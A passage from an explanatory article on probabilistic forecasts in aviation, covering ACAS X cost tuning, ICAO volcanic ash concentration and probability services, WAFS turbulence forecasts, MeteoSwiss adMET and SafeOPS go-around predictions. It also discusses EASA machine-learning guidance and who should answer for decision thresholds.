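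Flight tests cover far fewer encounters than the simulation but do not depend on it. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, which helped correct the simulation, and then tried the system on flights across the United States for nine months. The second trial led to changes in the traffic alerts, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft before any advisory, and in the software that tracks those aircraft. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast every advisory they issue, so regulators can keep checking how the systems behave in service.

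The costs are also a choice. Over 15 months, the designers ran simulations, looked at the collision risk and the number of alerts, and changed the costs or the logic until the balance was acceptable. They did not calculate the costs from the price of an accident or a needless climb. Regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers all had a say in the published standard. The resulting ratio between the cost of a collision and the cost of an alert implicitly sets how many alerts are acceptable to avoid one collision, much as a dispatcher makes a tradeoff by choosing a threshold.

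Some requirements do not fit into the table, so ACAS X adds further penalties when it looks up an advisory, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. These penalties move its choices away from the calculated optimum, and the engineers have to test the complete system, not only the table.

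## Probability services and the people who use them

ACAS X computes probabilities but shows the pilot only an instruction. Several weather services, by contrast, have begun sending probabilities to airlines and airports, so someone outside the forecast office has to decide what chance of ash, turbulence or fog is too high.

### Volcanic ash concentrations

Volcanic ash can damage or stop a jet engine. Nine Volcanic Ash Advisory Centres, each responsible for part of the world, warn airlines where it is. Their traditional advisories outline "discernible" ash, which satellites or other instruments can detect, and crews also avoid ash they can see. Neither criterion is a good guide to danger. According to ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026), the thinnest ash an observer can see ranges from 0.01 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre, depending on the light and the viewing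 angle, so the cut-off for avoiding visible ash varies a thousandfold. The satellites' lower limit of about 0.1 to 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre varies less, but it depends on the instrument's sensitivity rather than on how much ash an engine can tolerate.

The new service forecasts the ash concentration at points a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 kilometres from north to south), in twelve layers of 5,000 feet. The forecasts run to 24 hours in three-hour steps. The old advisories use six-hour steps and simple outlines that sometimes cover more airspace than the ash does. A second data set gives the probability that the concentration at each point will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre. A third outlines the areas of low, medium, high and very high concentration.

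The centres obtain the probabilities by combining several forecast scenarios. The scenarios differ partly because nobody knows exactly how high the ash went. When Lewotobi Laki-laki in Indonesia erupted on 17 June 2025, the ground observatory reported ash up to 38,000 feet, but satellite temperature readings indicated 53,000 feet, according to ICAO's *Combined APAC VAAC Management Report* (2026). Winds change with height, so forecasts based on the two figures would put the ash in different places a few hours later.

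An airline using these forecasts needs to know what ash concentration its engines can tolerate and decide what probability of exceeding it justifies rerouting. As an invented example, suppose an airline may fly in ash of up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre, a detour costs $8,000, and flying through thicker ash costs $100,000 in inspections and repairs. The airline should then reroute when the probability of exceeding 2 milligrams is above 8%. If two routes both have a forecast of 1.5 milligrams, which ICAO classes as "low", but the chance of exceeding 2 milligrams is 3% on one and 30% on the other, the airline should fly the first and avoid the second.

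ICAO describes a more modest use of the probabilities, which is to help users judge how far to trust the single concentration forecast. With their help, an airline that still avoids all ash may be able to leave a smaller margin around it.

Each probability applies to a single grid point, but a flight crosses many. If ten points on a route each have a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 2% if the same scenarios exceed it at every point, 18% if the points are independent, and 20% if no scenario exceeds it at more than one point. An airline would need the individual scenarios to tell these cases apart, and the three data sets don't include them.

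### Which centres provide it

London and Toulouse have provided the service since 27 November 2025. ICAO recommended that the other seven centres start on 26 November 2026. The table shows what the centres reported earlier in 2026, and how many ash advisories each issued in 2025 as a rough measure of how busy they are.

| Centre | Advisories in 2025 | Concentration service |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 5,669 | planned for November 2026 |
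| Washington | 5,582 | developing its models and data service |
| Tokyo | 1,733 | after a system update due in early 2028 |
| Anchorage | 285 | preparing for late 2026 |
| Wellington | 259 | planned for November 2026 |
| Toulouse | 126 | in service |
| Buenos Aires | 109 | software expected by mid-2026 |
| London | 6 | in service |
| Montreal | 2 | forecasting programs in development |

ICAO recommends that centres start the service in November 2026 and expects to make it mandatory in late 2030. Tokyo's schedule rules out a November 2026 start, and the other six centres were aiming for the end of the year. ICAO's volcano watch handbook lists the centres that provide the service.

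London and Toulouse issued about 1% of the world's advisories in 2025, while Darwin and Washington issued 82%. These counts exaggerate the gap in coverage, because many advisories concern small, routine eruptions, and for now the centres issue concentrations only for "significant" clouds that affect air traffic widely. Shelton-Mur and Burch reported in July 2026, in *Quantitative Volcanic Ash (QVA) Concentration Information Service*, that each centre was still deciding which clouds count as significant. The forecaster on duty also judges whether the data are good enough to issue, according to the *QVA Service Update* from MetService, the weather service that runs the Wellington centre. An airline that receives no concentration forecast therefore cannot conclude that the ash is thin.

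### How much of the benefit comes from probabilities

The Met Office, which runs the London Volcanic Ash Advisory Centre, estimates in *Clearing the air* (2025) that a repeat of the 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption, which closed much of Europe's airspace, would now cause half as much disruption.

The estimate does not separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the concentrations. An airline can use a single concentration forecast to fly through thin ash if the engine manufacturer has certified the engines for it and the national regulator has authorised the airline. That alone could reopen much airspace, since most of a widely dispersed cloud is thin. The finer grid also leaves out airspace that the old outlines included needlessly. The Met Office compares today with April 2010, so the estimate may include fifteen years of other improvements. To isolate the value of the probabilities,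 analysts could plan the same flights around the same simulated eruption twice, first with the concentrations alone and then with the probabilities added.

Checking the probabilities will be slow, because satellites commonly measure the total ash in a column of air, not its concentration at one height. ICAO gives the detection limit for a column as 0.2 grams per square metre. Spread evenly through a layer 1,000 metres thick, that is 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, but in a layer 100 metres thick it is 2 milligrams per cubic metre. The same reading can therefore mean "low" or "medium" ash. Weather can also hide the ash, which leaves few observations to check a model against. After Marapi in Sumatra erupted on 15 March 2026, the Darwin centre lost sight of the ash among rain clouds and used its computer model to judge how fast the ash was clearing.

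The centres had a live trial four days before the launch, when Hayli Gubbi in Ethiopia erupted and sent ash up to 50,000 feet. Toulouse published its first concentration and probability maps, and London's model gave largely consistent results. This is reassuring about the software but weak evidence of calibration, because two models given the same wrong ash height can produce similar wrong results. The thousands of grid points in one cloud also count as little more than one independent case. Toulouse pointed out that many volcanoes have no observatory to supply the height.

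### Turbulence, icing and thunderstorms from 2028

Ash is rare, but every long flight has to plan for turbulence and storms. The world area forecast centres, which supply weather data for flight planning across the globe, intend to add probabilities in November 2028. According to ICAO's *World Area Forecast System (WAFS) probabilistic forecasts*, the forecasts will cover 6 to 48 hours ahead on a half-degree grid and give the probability of three hazards:

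- moderate or severe icing, at five heights from 5,000 to 24,000 feet
- turbulence above a moderate and a severe limit, at six heights from 24,000 to 45,000 feet
- thunderstorm clouds with tops above 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000 feet

Today's icing forecast gives only a severity category. The turbulence forecast gives a single value of the eddy dissipation rate, which measures how rough the air is regardless of the aircraft. In an example from ICAO, the single forecast shows no severe turbulence over parts of Asia and South America where some ensemble members show it.

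Different decisions on the same flight need different probability thresholds for such an area. Delaying the meal service or keeping passengers in their seats causes little disruption and may be worthwhile at a chance of a few per cent, whereas a long detour is justified only at a much higher chance. The airlines' association IATA expects airlines to use the forecasts for both kinds of decision and for choosing the fuel load.

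The limits of 0.20 for moderate turbulence and 0.45 for severe are based on the effect on a medium-sized aircraft. The same air affects a smaller aircraft more strongly, and no one has published equivalent limits for other sizes. If an operator of small jets sets its own severe limit at 0.30, the probability it needs lies between the published probabilities of exceeding 0.45 and 0.20. If those are 1% and 15%, the range is too wide for most decisions.

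ICAO explains that the probabilities come from the spread of the ensemble and mentions no correction against past observations. Raw ensemble counts are usually overconfident, so an airline should check the probabilities against its own flights before it applies a threshold. Turbulence forecasts are easier to check than ash forecasts because thousands of aircraft fly through the forecast areas daily. But crews avoid the areas with the highest forecast probabilities, so there will be the fewest observations for checking the probabilities that matter most.

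### adMET in Switzerland

MeteoSwiss put adMET into daily operation for airports and air traffic control in January 2026. According to Landmann, Attinger and colleagues (2026), in *adMET*, the system combines an ensemble of detailed weather simulations, current observations and machine learning to produce calibrated probabilities for up to 30 hours ahead. It covers low visibility, low cloud, wind limits and thunderstorms, and relates each forecast to limits that matter to the airport, so users don't have to interpret raw weather values.

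That design addresses a problem MeteoSwiss met early. One of the main requests from its customers was for "correct numbers", according to a MeteoSwiss conference poster from the development period. On the poster, MeteoSwiss asked visitors whether they preferred the full uncertainty or a firm number that is sometimes wrong and leaves aircraft circling or abandoning their landings.

A single number can be a poor basis for planning capacity at Zurich airport, which handles between 24 and 40 aircraft movements an hour, depending largely on wind and visibility. If there is a 70% chance of weather that allows 40 and a 30% chance of weather that allows 24, the average is about 35. A manager who schedules 35 will waste capacity if the weather is good and overload the airport if it is bad.

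The developers' machine-learning thunderstorm model raised fewer false alarms than the raw simulation but missed more storms. Because its probabilities were calibrated, a user who wants fewer misses can lower the probability threshold.

After the launch, Landmann and colleagues concluded that forecast skill was only part of the difficulty. Controllers, dispatchers and the staff who manage aircraft on the apron work to tight deadlines, and a probability helps them only if they trust it, can read it at a glance and know what it means for their work. MeteoSwiss therefore changed the display repeatedly in response to users and trained them to use it. It also kept human forecasters in charge, with the automated forecast as a first guess. The system's makers report early feedback that bottlenecks are recognised earlier and coordination is smoother, but they give no figures and no comparison with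 the period before the launch.

### Go-around predictions for controllers

SafeOPS, a European research project that finished in 2022, studied how controllers would use go-around predictions. When an arriving aircraft reached set distances from the runway, the project's model estimated the probability that it would go around. A warning matters most when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two flight paths conflict.

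The model was trained on 227,044 approaches to Munich, including 646 go-arounds, or 2.85 per thousand. The project published the percentage of alerts that were correct and the percentage of go-arounds that the model caught. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds and the counts below.

| Distance from runway | Go-arounds caught, of 129 | False alarms | Share of alerts correct |
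|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nautical miles | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 6 nautical miles | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 4 nautical miles | 27 | 4 | 87% |
| 2 nautical miles | 44 | 6 | 88% |

The 91% therefore rests on only eleven alerts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%.

The model missed most go-arounds at every distance. When it gave no alert at 4 miles, the chance of a go-around was still 0.23%, compared with 0.28% for all approaches. SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* therefore warns controllers not to treat the absence of an alert as a prediction that the aircraft will land.

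For *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) held workshops with five air traffic controllers between June and August 2022. Each controller watched a simulated radar screen and gave instructions to an operator who flew two aircraft. One was waiting to take off, and the other was approaching in poor visibility, 5 miles behind an earlier arrival. In some runs the approaching aircraft broke off its landing 0.9 miles from the runway. The researchers scripted the predictions, which appeared as a change of colour on the screen.

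Controllers must keep the aircraft 3 nautical miles apart horizontally or 300 metres apart vertically when both are airborne. The table shows what happened after a correct alert and a false one.

| Alert | Aircraft goes around: separation | Aircraft goes around: controller's actions | Aircraft was going to land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | lost (1.93 miles apart) | 6 | normal landing and take-off |
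| At 2 miles | lost (2.07 miles apart) | 6 | normal landing and take-off |
| At 4 miles | kept (over 1,000 metres vertically) | 4 | landing lost |
| At 6 miles | kept (over 1,000 metres vertically) | 5 | take-off slot lost |

At 2 miles the alert came too late because the controller had already cleared the departing aircraft for take-off. At 4 miles the departing aircraft was on the runway without clearance, and the controllers held it there. This blocked the runway, so they had to order the arriving aircraft to go around. At 6 miles they kept the departing aircraft off the runway and let the arriving aircraft continue its approach. Correct alerts at 4 and 6 miles also cut the controller's actions after the go-around, when workload is highest, from three to one.

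These results show what an alert could make possible in one scenario with fixed speeds and weights. The researchers assumed that controllers would act on the alert, so the results do not measure how often they would. Beller, Özer and colleagues later used automated simulation to assess the risk of the new procedures, because the workshops had allowed only a few runs (*Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, 2024).

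### The threshold for a go-around alert

Beller and colleagues suggested using a cost-benefit analysis to set the minimum share of correct alerts. That share is an average over all alerts above the cut-off, whereas the threshold in the cost-loss rule applies to the least certain alert still worth acting on. If the alerts are right 87% of the time on average, the least certain may be right only half the time.

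The threshold for acting also changes with distance, so a single cut-off can't be right at every distance. Suppose, with invented costs, that a lost take-off slot costs $500, an unnecessary go-around $5,000 and a loss of separation $50,000. At 6 miles, acting costs a take-off slot whether the alert is right or wrong, so the threshold is 500/50,000, or 1%. At 4 miles, acting costs $5,000 if the aircraft would have landed and almost nothing extra if it would have gone around anyway, so the odds must exceed 5,000/50,000, which is a probability of about 9%.

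Both thresholds are far below what the controllers wanted. They asked for a minimum probability before anything appeared on the screen, to avoid nuisance warnings, and SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* (2023) advises showing only go-arounds with a high probability. My invented figures leave out the attention that each alert takes from other aircraft. Including it would raise the thresholds, though probably not to 50% or more, because a loss of separation is so serious.

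The 4-mile tactic would also spoil the records needed for recalibration. When a controller orders a go-around because of a false alert, the prediction looks correct. Re-fitting the model to such records would raise its probabilities and produce more false alerts. A warning of a slippery runway has the reverse problem, since treating the runway makes a correct warning look false. Developers could avoid both problems by recording which outcomes followed an intervention and leaving them out of the re-fitting.

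### Evidence on whether people decide better

SafeOPS showed controllers only a colour, so it did not test whether they decide better with a probability than with a category. Its interviews and workshops do show resistance to both. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) reports that some users would be happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had already started. Even this signal would save time, because pilots fly the aircraft first and call the controller last, and it would be easier to certify. The guidelines also describe difficulty in understanding a displayed probability as a human limitation that designers must allow for.

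Controllers also wanted to know the cause of each prediction, although they might have no time to read it in heavy traffic. According to SafeOPS, knowing the cause would help them learn how the tool works. If crews have been reporting strong crosswinds and the tool gives "wind" as the cause, the prediction makes sense to the controller. But a plausible cause does not make the probability more accurate, so it could also increase trust in a badly calibrated model.

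The FAA's 2012 trial at San Francisco measured real decisions. However, neither it nor the SafeOPS workshops gave one group a probability and another group the same information as a category, so neither study can show which form people use better.

False alarms are the main reason to expect a difference. In the worked example, a dispatcher who always follows the 200-day alert pays $180,000 over the 1,000 days. But 155 of the 200 alerts are false, so the dispatcher may start to ignore them. Ignoring half of them at random raises the total to $355,000. An alert on only the 50 foggiest days costs $255,000 if always followed, so the 200-day alert is better only if the dispatcher follows at least 79% of its warnings.

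Probabilities could limit the damage by showing a weary dispatcher which warnings to ignore. Ignoring the warning on 100 of the 150 days with a 10% forecast, and on none of the days with a 60% forecast, costs $230,000. This calculation assumes a sensible dispatcher and isn't evidence of how real dispatchers behave. Someone who finds percentages confusing might do worse with them than with a plain alert.

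An experiment could settle the matter by giving controllers or dispatchers the same forecasts in four forms: a category, a category with the threshold explained, a probability, and a probability with a recommended action. It would have to run at realistic event rates, since false alarms wear down trust over time. That is hard for go-arounds because alerts would be rare. With the Munich model's cut-off at 4 miles, a controller who handles 30 arrivals an hour would see an alert about once in 50 hours and a false one about once in 380 hours. Testing forecasts of fog, thunderstorms or arrival demand would give results much sooner.

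### What European guidance asks for

Any machine learning system that reaches controllers or pilots in Europe will need approval. The EU's aviation safety agency set out what it expects in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2024). The paper covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight.

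EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives and a basis for later formal regulation. It is not yet a rule, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. The objectives address, among other challenges, the particular uncertainties that machine learning introduces and the limits to how well people can understand a statistical model. Under the concept paper, the developer therefore has to manage uncertainty, and the applicant has to show how in the safety case.

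SafeOPS compared its work with the first issue, from 2021, which asks applicants to define metrics for the performance and reliability of the machine learning component. SafeOPS reported the share of alerts that were correct and the share of go-arounds it predicted, and left reliability for later work. Neither percentage measures calibration, so an applicant could report both in good faith for a model that states 30% for events that happen 5% of the time. A reliability diagram with uncertainty bands, made at the natural base rate, would show how well the model is calibrated.

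Beller and colleagues added guidelines for predictions that may not come true. Developers should examine what users do after each kind of outcome, including false alarms and misses, and weight each outcome by how likely it is. They should also train users not to read too much into the absence of an alert.

The first issue classifies systems that help people acquire or analyse information as level 1A and systems that support a decision as level 1B. SafeOPS placed its tool at 1B. A bare probability arguably belongs at 1A, because the user chooses the threshold for acting, whereas an alert that tells a controller when to act has a threshold built in. If EASA took that view, a developer who moved the threshold into the software would also have to justify it.

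### Who answers for the threshold

Several bodies already share responsibility for the ash service. ICAO's meteorology experts and the aerospace manufacturers' association agreed on the four concentration limits. Engine manufacturers certify what their engines can withstand, and national regulators authorise airlines to fly in thin ash. Airlines then use the certified limits to plan their flights, which the Met Office calls risk-based planning. These arrangements do not set how likely ash must be to exceed the limit before an aircraft must turn away. ICAO leaves that to each operator's safety management programme, which the regulator oversees.

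Under a clear division of responsibility, the forecaster would be responsible for calibration, the regulator for the highest acceptable chance of a serious accident, and the operator for any stricter threshold that its own costs justify. Each would then handle the part it has the information for, because the forecaster doesn't know an airline's fuel costs, and the airline has too few cases of its own to tell whether events forecast at 2% happen about 2% of the time.

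The division breaks down if forecasters add a safety margin to their probabilities. Suppose a regulator forbids flights without alternate fuel when the chance of fog is 2% or more, and a cautious forecaster doubles every probability in the worked example. Days with a 1% chance of fog are now forecast at 2%, so the airline must load alternate fuel every day, and its costs rise from $180,000 to $500,000. The forecaster has in effect cut the regulator's limit to 1% without telling anyone. A forecaster who understates the chance of fog in effect raises the limit, also without telling anyone.

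Letting each user adjust the threshold can make alerts inconsistent. SafeOPS's controllers asked for a display they could customise, so two controllers on successive shifts might see different alerts for the same aircraft. Ross Keith found that forecasters in the same office differed in their attitude to risk. An air traffic organisation would avoid inconsistent alerts by setting one threshold for each runway and distance and publishing its reasons.

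Probabilities also make it harder for an airline to blame the forecast when it meets fog. It can do so if the TAF did not include fog, but if it flew without extra fuel on a stated 4% chance, it accepted the risk knowingly. That decision may have been right, and one bad outcome does not prove it wrong. This may be partly why customers ask for correct numbers. In the Adelaide case, neither company policy nor the regulations required extra fuel for a stated 20% chance of fog. An operator can protect both its passengers and its staff by writing down its probability threshold for extra fuel before the flight, along with the costs used to set it, and reviewing it against a long record of forecasts instead of the latest diversion.
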